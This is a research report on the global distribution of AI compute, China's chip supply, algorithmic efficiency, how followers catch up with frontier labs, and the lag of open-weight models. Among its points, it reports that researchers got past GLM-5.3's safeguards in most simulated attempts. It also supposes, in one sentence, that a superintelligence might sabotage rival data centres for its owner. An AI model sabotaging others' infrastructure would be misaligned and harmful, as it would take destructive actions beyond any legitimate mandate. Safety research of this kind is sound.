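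Estimates of China's share of world compute vary widely depending on whether they count smuggled and rented chips. Chinese companies own a little over 5% if smuggled chips are excluded. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the compute made since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure is roughly 14% when rented chips are included.

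### The memory bottleneck and Huawei's output

China can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip factory, could produce tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory dies and connecting them with thousands of tiny wires, is scarcer. China's largest memory company, CXMT, has only recently begun to make it in volume. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026.

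Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e because each is far more powerful. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6% across the range of the estimates. Half of Huawei's chips use slower memory and are meant for one stage of inference. The other half add up to about 500,000 H100e. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China.

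The forecast for 2028 assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. CXMT raises the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and Huawei gets 65% of the result, down from 75%, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much as CXMT. Huawei then makes just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. The gap has two parts:

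gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026, counting only chips with Chinese HBM, this is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. In 2028 it is 11 × 9.1, or about 100. The first factor falls because China catches up quickly in memory. The second rises because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, since SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own machines of this kind before 2030.

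The 1% figure is probably too low as a prediction of Huawei's actual output, because most of its chips today use smuggled, stockpiled or slower memory. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI makes a rougher calculation for 2030, using the generous assumptions that China will start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, an 18-fold increase from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. This is 12 to 18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028, but 60 to 90% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China could therefore have enough chips of its own for superintelligence while remaining far behind the United States.

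Many of Huawei's chips may deliver less than these totals imply. Huawei's software is years less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei tries to compensate by linking far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in a design due at the end of 2026, but it hasn't published measurements showing how well this works.

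### Seven months behind

Chinese developers have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, despite having much less compute, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and American companies developed every model at the frontier throughout. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, close to the 144.9 of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level in cyber skills with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

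One can work out how long the lag would be if training compute were all that mattered:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(annual growth in compute)

Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer with a tenth as much should trail by about 17 months. A seven-month lag would correspond to having about 40% of the leader's training compute. Chinese developers appear to have had much less. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP and scored 145.1 in November 2025. Four months earlier, Grok 4 had scored 147.4 using roughly 120 times as much compute. Grok 4 is an extreme case, but Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which scored 150, also used far more compute than Kimi, about 16 times as much.

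Part of the explanation is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given score, and followers learn those methods from published work, open-weight models and distillation (training on a stronger model's output). The leaders also use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers, so comparing total chip stocks exaggerates the difference between final training runs. And the scores cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies kept their best models in-house for longer than Chinese companies did, the real lag would be greater than the measured one.

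The index also measures how good one copy of a model is, not how many copies a country has the chips to run. The number of copies matters a lot for automated AI research, where a country with a tenth of the chips could run perhaps a tenth as many AI researchers and test far fewer of their ideas. A seven-month lag in models today could therefore become much longer once AI systems do most of the research.

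### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls have good evidence on chips. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on which of two measures of chip speed is used. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The restrictions on memory and lithography seem to matter most, because they limit what China can make as well as what it can buy.

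The opposing view is based on how close Chinese models are to American ones. After four years of controls, Chinese companies can still copy an American advance within the year. Smuggling also brought in about as much compute as legal imports did. The controls may even have given Chinese companies a reason to help Huawei improve its software, which they might not have done if Nvidia's chips were freely available. IFP replies that the Chinese government would create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States did. The Hong Kong stockpile supports IFP's argument, since China held back chips it could have had.

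No one can observe what China would have done without controls. American companies might have led anyway, because they had more money and an earlier start. The evidence suggests that the controls have greatly reduced China's compute but have reduced the quality of its best models much less. This is a mixed precedent for a rule meant to prevent superintelligence. Chip controls could keep China from building superintelligence first if finding out how to build it takes enormous amounts of compute, but they have been poor at stopping China from following American companies' advances.

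### Which Chinese firms could do it

China's specialist laboratories would need investors or the state to pay for a year of research around a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, which would cost $6 billion to $14 billion. The investment firm Evli puts the revenues of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) only on the order of a billion dollars. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined annualised revenue Epoch AI put at $105 billion in August 2026. That suggests about $10 billion a year for all six, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

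ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can draw on large advertising, shopping and games businesses, but chips are their main difficulty. The American licences covered 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, and 75,000 for Alibaba. Even if every chip had been delivered, ByteDance and Tencent would each have had only a little over half of the chips required to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 100 days. ByteDance is the strongest candidate because it also rents so much computing power abroad. Alibaba has a cloud business, its own chip division and a site with 130,000 H100 equivalents.

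Huawei could keep more of its chips instead of selling them, but its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of only around 105,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run there would take about nine months, even if Huawei's Ascend chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's.

The Chinese government could also combine the companies' chips. China has roughly 1.8 million H100e within its borders, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Much of this consists of old or weak chips of many types, scattered among companies that need them for customers, so a national project could use far less than all of it. But half would exceed the 830,000 H100e that a year of research at OpenAI's ratio requires. Releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add a third to the stock, all of one modern type, and would need only the Chinese government's approval. A reasonable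 count for China is therefore one national project, or two or three company projects, with ByteDance and Alibaba most likely to lead them. All would start well behind the largest American developers, which have been expanding much faster.

### Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

Subtracting the American and Chinese shares leaves the rest of the world with about 18% of the compute made since 2022. This would be enough for several frontier projects, but it is spread over dozens of countries, and American cloud companies own some of it. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute behind frontier models.

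Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 had already reached 139.3 and OpenAI's o3 146.8. The European Union wants to provide more compute through "gigafactories", large AI data centres that would each have about 100,000 advanced chips under the European Commission's February 2025 plan. If each chip were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, which is about right for Nvidia's B200, one site could do a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under four months. It could not also support the experiments needed for that run, and researchers and companies across Europe would be competing for time on it. A European frontier project would probably have to take over several sites, which would require governments to agree on who should run the project.

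The Gulf states have money and energy, and G42's planned site in Abu Dhabi could reach 2 million H100 equivalents, more than any single developer was using at the end of 2025. But the United States controls the supply of chips, and the site's tenants provide most of the expertise. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

South Korea may be better placed to build frontier AI than its current models suggest. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than a quarter of a million chips to the government and four companies there, or over 600,000 H100e if all the chips are B200-class. The buyers would have enough for a frontier project only if they pooled their chips. Two of the three main HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are also South Korean. Japan has important makers of chip equipment, such as Tokyo Electron,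 but depends on foreign AI chips. India also depends on foreign AI chips and has no comparable leverage over the supply chain.

A country can hold a position in the AI supply chain without being able to build AI alone. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish where a firm has its headquarters from where it produces. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions they list, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one, and neither headquarters nor production guarantees government control. The Netherlands could slow other builders by refusing to let ASML sell lithography machines, and South Korea could do so by withholding memory, but neither could become a builder itself.

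Only China could now attempt a frontier project without American chips, and it would progress slowly. In 2026, Huawei's chips with Chinese-made memory amount to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, three-quarters of them with a slower type of memory. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could in principle work together to make AI chips without Nvidia, but their factories also use American tools.

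A government that already has American chips on its territory could start a frontier project sooner by seizing them. It would lose access to repairs and new chips, but the seized chips would keep working. If G42's site reaches its planned size, the United Arab Emirates would have enough chips in one place for a frontier project, provided it could find people to run it.

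## How falling training costs let more actors catch up

An actor with too few chips to train an AI system today may have enough in a few years without buying more, because reaching the same level of ability takes less and less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two early examples of falling training costs. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

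Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The rest comes from algorithmic efficiency. Better model designs, training methods and data reduce the arithmetic needed to reach the same ability. This gain multiplies with the gain from cheaper chips, so if the arithmetic falls threefold a year, the cost in dollars falls about 4.5-fold (3 × 1.49). Unlike cheaper chips, better algorithms help a government that cannot buy new chips, because it can train more capable models on the ones it already has.

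### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from models whose training compute, ability and release date they know or can estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

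C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of using more compute with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama gives an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better recipes therefore reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. This result is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4, and estimating it from the Llama 3.1 models gives 20.

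The Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, it found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the compute fell. Each trend line rests on only a few models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that one of them implies a 30,000-fold efficiency gain per year.

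A third approach is to run experiments. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold, though the combined gain was smaller than the two multiplied together.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed ability | Range given |
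|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models only | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Ho and others' earlier study, from 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, median across ability levels | 16× | |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | |

Even the widest ranges may be too narrow. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI cites a critic who found that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates, including one based on falling prices for running models, into a rate equivalent to about 2.5× a year.

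Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. MIRI's figures include the savings from training on a stronger model's outputs, which a follower can do only if the leader lets people use its model. The figures therefore suit a case where the leader sells its best model to the public. If a laboratory kept its superintelligence secret, a lower rate would be more appropriate. The calculations below mostly use 3×, with 10× as the fast case.

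### Three actors and one capability

Pilz and colleagues describe how an investment of i dollars becomes performance in two steps. Chip prices determine how many operations the money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce:

performance = f_algorithms(f_chips(i))

When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given investment produces better performance, including for the actor that already invests the most.

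Their example has three actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Each keeps its annual spending constant, has equal access to new methods and can use only models it trains itself. At first, none can reach "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company and finally the individual. By then, the large investor has reached much better performance.

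The example has no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose X takes 3×10²⁷ FLOP at first and efficiency triples every year. At $1.4 billion per 10²⁷ FLOP, the large investor's $1.4 billion buys a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the company's $14 million buys 10²⁵ and the individual's $1,400 buys 10²¹. With fixed budgets, the large investor reaches X after one year, the company after 5.2 years and the individual after 13.6. When the company reaches X, the large investor's budget buys the equivalent of 3×10²⁹ FLOP at the original efficiency, a hundred times what X first required.

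The large investor is far beyond X by then, but its lead over the company has not grown, because it still has a hundred times as much compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, this ratio gives a lead of 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 points, at any date. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5.

The large investor's lead grows if it raises its spending faster than the others, as has happened. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

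### The catch-up formula

The same reasoning gives the delay between a leader's success and a follower's. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g each year and the follower's training compute grows by a factor h. After t years, the task takes gᵗ times less compute than the leader used, and the follower has hᵗ times as much as it did when the leader succeeded. The follower catches up when these two gains together equal the original ratio between their compute:

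delay in years = ln(leader's compute at first success ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(g × h)

If efficiency triples every year, a follower with 1% of the leader's compute faces a delay of ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years, when its compute is fixed. If its compute also triples every year, the delay is ln(100) ÷ ln(9), or about 2.1 years. If it spends a fixed number of dollars on the latest chips, its compute grows by 49% a year and the delay is 3.1 years.

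| Yearly efficiency gain | Follower's compute | Delay with 10% of leader's compute | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Fixed | 5.1 years | 10.2 years | 15.3 years |
| 1.57× | Triples yearly | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 3× | Fixed | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 3× | Triples yearly | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 10× | Fixed | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
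| 10× | Triples yearly | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

The follower's delay grows with the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, so extra compute gives the leader little extra time. If training efficiency triples yearly and the follower's compute is fixed, doubling the leader's advantage adds less than eight months to the delay. A follower that can keep buying chips depends much less on the rate of efficiency gains, which nobody knows well.

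The formula assumes that the follower has methods as good as the leader's from the day the leader succeeds. If the follower gets each new method d years late, its delay increases by d × ln(g) ÷ ln(g × h). One year of secrecy would therefore add a year to the delay if the follower's compute were fixed, but only six months if efficiency and the follower's compute were both tripling. The follower also has to carry out the training run, which might take three months.

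### How quickly real followers caught up

Past cases give a rough check. Dividing the cost or compute of the first success by that of the later one shows how much efficiency improved in between. For ImageNet and GPT-3, the comparison is in dollars, so it also includes the effect of cheaper chips.

| First result | Matched by | Delay | Reduction in cost or compute | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
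| 93% on ImageNet, 2017 | Later classifiers | 4 years | 200× | 3.8× |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Mosaic | 2 years | 10× | 3.2× |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 10× | 1,000× |
| Grok 4, 2025 | GPT-5 | 1 month | 5× | 240 million× |

The two older cases fit an efficiency gain of around threefold a year. The newer ones give implausibly high rates because some developers started with better methods than others. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, but OpenAI already had more efficient training methods than xAI, so it did not make all its savings in that month.

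DeepSeek's case is more relevant to superintelligence because o1 introduced a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and speculatively guesses 4×10²⁵ for o1. Even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the formula would have predicted a year's delay for a run of R1's size. Learning that the idea worked seems to have mattered more than gradual improvement in efficiency. Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months.

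In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that it rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Both claims could be true, because a model can match the leaders on general benchmarks while trailing them in hacking. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes K3 mainly to good work on known methods, with far fewer resources than the American leaders have, and only a little to copying their models' outputs.

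Chinese developers' average lag of seven months provides another check on the formula. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute, compute growth alone implies a lag of 17 months. A threefold yearly efficiency gain shortens this to ten months, and a tenfold gain shortens it to seven. This agrees with Epoch AI's best guess, but a threefold gain would fit just as well if the Chinese developers had a fifth of the leader's compute instead of a tenth.

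Followers catch up less smoothly than the formula implies. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each period, a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach, and the others then work out how to copy it. Superintelligence might begin another such period, with a gap that starts large but closes quickly. The cases above also leave out followers who tried and failed, so the typical delay is probably longer than they suggest.

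### Why catching up could be harder

Large efficiency gains may appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In small runs, the total gain was below 100-fold.

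A follower whose compute doesn't grow would miss much of this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the same study that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the path of growing training runs, but only every 13 months for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. For a follower whose compute stays at 1% of the leader's current level, the slower rate would lengthen the delay from 3.9 years to 7.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as compute keeps growing. In that case, a follower with fixed compute might never catch up.

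This objection is serious, but the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the leader trains with 10²⁷ FLOP, a follower with 1% of that compute would train with 10²⁵, ten million times more than the largest experiment. The follower could also use a transformer, and would miss only the gains that appear between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody knows how large those gains are. The Dwarkesh Podcast researchers suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would favour followers.

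Followers also need compute for research experiments. If a follower has enough compute for a final run 1% as large as the leader's but must use nine-tenths of it on experiments, its final run can be only 0.1% as large. That adds 2.1 years to the delay if its compute is fixed and efficiency triples yearly. Copying reduces the number of experiments needed but doesn't eliminate them. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot keep up at the frontier, although training on the leaders' outputs may make up much of the difference. It argues that most advantages small developers have are also available to large ones, which can read small developers' papers too and can pay more for researchers.

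A follower that trains a superintelligent model still has fewer chips than the leader to run it on. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Running costs are also falling quickly. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, about 3-fold of it due to better algorithms, and Epoch AI put the fall in the price of AI at 13-fold in September 2026. The leader benefits from cheaper running costs too, so a follower with 1% of its chips could still run only about 1% as many copies. Those copies may be enough to cause a disaster, but the follower would be poorly placed to compete in research or war.

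The leader might also use its head start to stop others. Pilz and colleagues mention milder ways of protecting a lead, such as tying customers to the leader's products and using early profits to squeeze out competitors. A superintelligence might do much more, such as sabotage rivals' data centres or help its owner buy up the supply of chips. In the formula, this would push the follower's compute growth, h, below 1. If efficiency triples every year, the leader would have to cut the follower's compute by two-thirds every year to keep it from ever catching up. Slowing a follower is much easier, since just stopping it from adding chips doubles the delay in the worked case.

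### A fixed threshold or a race

Suppose superintelligence is a fixed threshold, and someone first crosses it in early 2027 with a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by then. If each developer had released three to six of these models, there would be five to ten such developers. If training efficiency and these developers' compute both tripled every year, they could all have enough compute to cross the threshold by about early 2029.

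The number of actors able to do this would keep rising after that. Completing the original run in 100 days would take about 2.9 million H100s. After five years, the same result would take about 12,000 if efficiency tripled each year, or 29 if it grew tenfold each year. These are extrapolations, and they could be far too optimistic for small actors if the gains depend on scale. But a limit on training compute would have to fall as quickly as the compute needed to stay effective, and Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

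If only the most capable systems matter, however, as they might in a contest for military or economic dominance, the serious competitors would be those with nearly as much compute as the leader. A follower that starts with 1% of the leader's compute and triples it every year would have only 0.36% of the leader's compute after two years if the leader's grew fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had a little over a third as much compute as OpenAI, by Epoch AI's estimates. If their training compute was in the same proportion, SpaceXAI would be less than six months behind according to the formula, with both rates set to three.

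Which of these counts matters for safety depends on whether a stronger system can protect people from a weaker one. In computer security it might, if the leader's AI finds and fixes flaws before a follower's AI can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. For dangers like that, the relevant count includes every actor that passes the threshold, even those that do so late.

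A leader's advantage could also shrink if ability has a practical ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then even the largest investor could improve on them very little. If superintelligence has a similar ceiling in designing weapons, an actor that builds it four years after the first could end up about as dangerous.

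## How models, methods and data spread

Followers take a lot from the leaders, although the catch-up formula assumes that each follower trains its own system. They download models whose weights are public, train on a stronger model's answers, read published research and sometimes steal. A follower that obtains a finished model can use it within days, but building a better one takes much longer because the weights don't come with the data and training methods that produced them.

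### What comes with an open-weight model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone can now download the weights. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Ten H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could barely hold the model, and renting them costs about $20 an hour in total.

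The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open weights benefit users because they can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on nobody changing or withdrawing it. For the same reasons, the developer can't monitor its use or ban anyone. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

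Someone who downloads an open model still lacks its data but can improve the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai kept the previous model's base and attributed all of the new model's gains to post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. Someone who started from open weights could do the same and skip the long first stage of training on text. They would need their own practice tasks and enough chips for post-training, and they would be starting from a model already months behind the frontier. To take the lead, they would probably also need a new base model, and therefore the computing power of a frontier developer.

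### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI each tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Mozilla used data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers hacking skills.

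| Measurement | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, average since January 2023 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average for January to May | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general tests | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI, hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, questions about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
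| Barry, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |

Some of the differences come from how the lag is measured. Epoch AI allows for noise by recalculating its index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. It treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If it instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months, close to the figure for hacking.

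The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, it was 64 days behind the closed model it matched. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag grows every day until the next open release, so an average over several months is longer than the lag on a release day.

Results also vary widely between tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5. By that test alone it had no lag, but it did worse on other hacking tests, and Barry's index combines several. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on 291 offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's range of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months it measured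 for most of 2025. But its comparison came too early to show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The lag is longer on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, the private tests give the more accurate estimate of the lag. But part of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, where setup errors can lower the scores.

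All of these measurements start the clock when a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have had it for months by then. The difference in actual ability is:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

The lag measured between public releases understates the true lag when the leader holds its model back for longer than the follower does. If the leader waits four months and the follower two weeks, a measured lag of three months means a true lag of six and a half. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. According to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 was similarly strong at building complete attacks about five months later. The lag figures would not include a superintelligence that a laboratory built but never released.

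### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Companies routinely make cheaper versions of their own models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The numbers are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them without its account records.

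In July 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He gave the public no proof. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected to the lack of evidence, some of whom pointed to K3's technical innovations. According to the blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the two models were released only 37 days apart, too little time to train a leading model.

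Moonshot's reply is convincing if the charge is that it trained K3 on Fable 5's answers from the start, since a full training run might take three months. The reply is weaker if Moonshot used those answers only at the end of post-training. Moonshot could also have used answers from earlier Claude models, if Anthropic's February allegation is true.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can bring a smaller model close to the original's score. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, and a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers. Smaller models trained the same way did worse, with 55.5% for one with 7 billion parameters and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.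 Spread over 13 million exchanges, that would be about 7,700 tokens each, which is plausible for long programming sessions.

The amount of compute that distillation saves varies widely by subject. It cut the training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on one set of mathematics problems, and several-fold on a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI weakly guesses that, over a broad range of abilities, distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. If distillation saved three-quarters of the compute and efficiency tripled every year, a follower with a fixed amount of compute, a tenth of the leader's, would lag by ten months instead of 2.1 years.

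The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this was true a few months earlier but is not always true now, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Both views are compatible with distillation being only one part of a model's training. A developer that distils a competitor's reasoning ability still has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. If that goes well, the new model can surpass the original.

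Distillation therefore helps developers catch up with the leader but does little to help them overtake it. It also works only while the leader gives people access to its best model, though a leader that withdrew access would lose the revenue it brings in.

### Published research

A paper can be more useful than a model to an actor that already has chips and staff, because it explains methods for building models. DeepSeek, for instance, published one method that reduces the memory a model needs and another that simplifies reinforcement learning. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with open-source reinforcement-learning software that other developers can use too.

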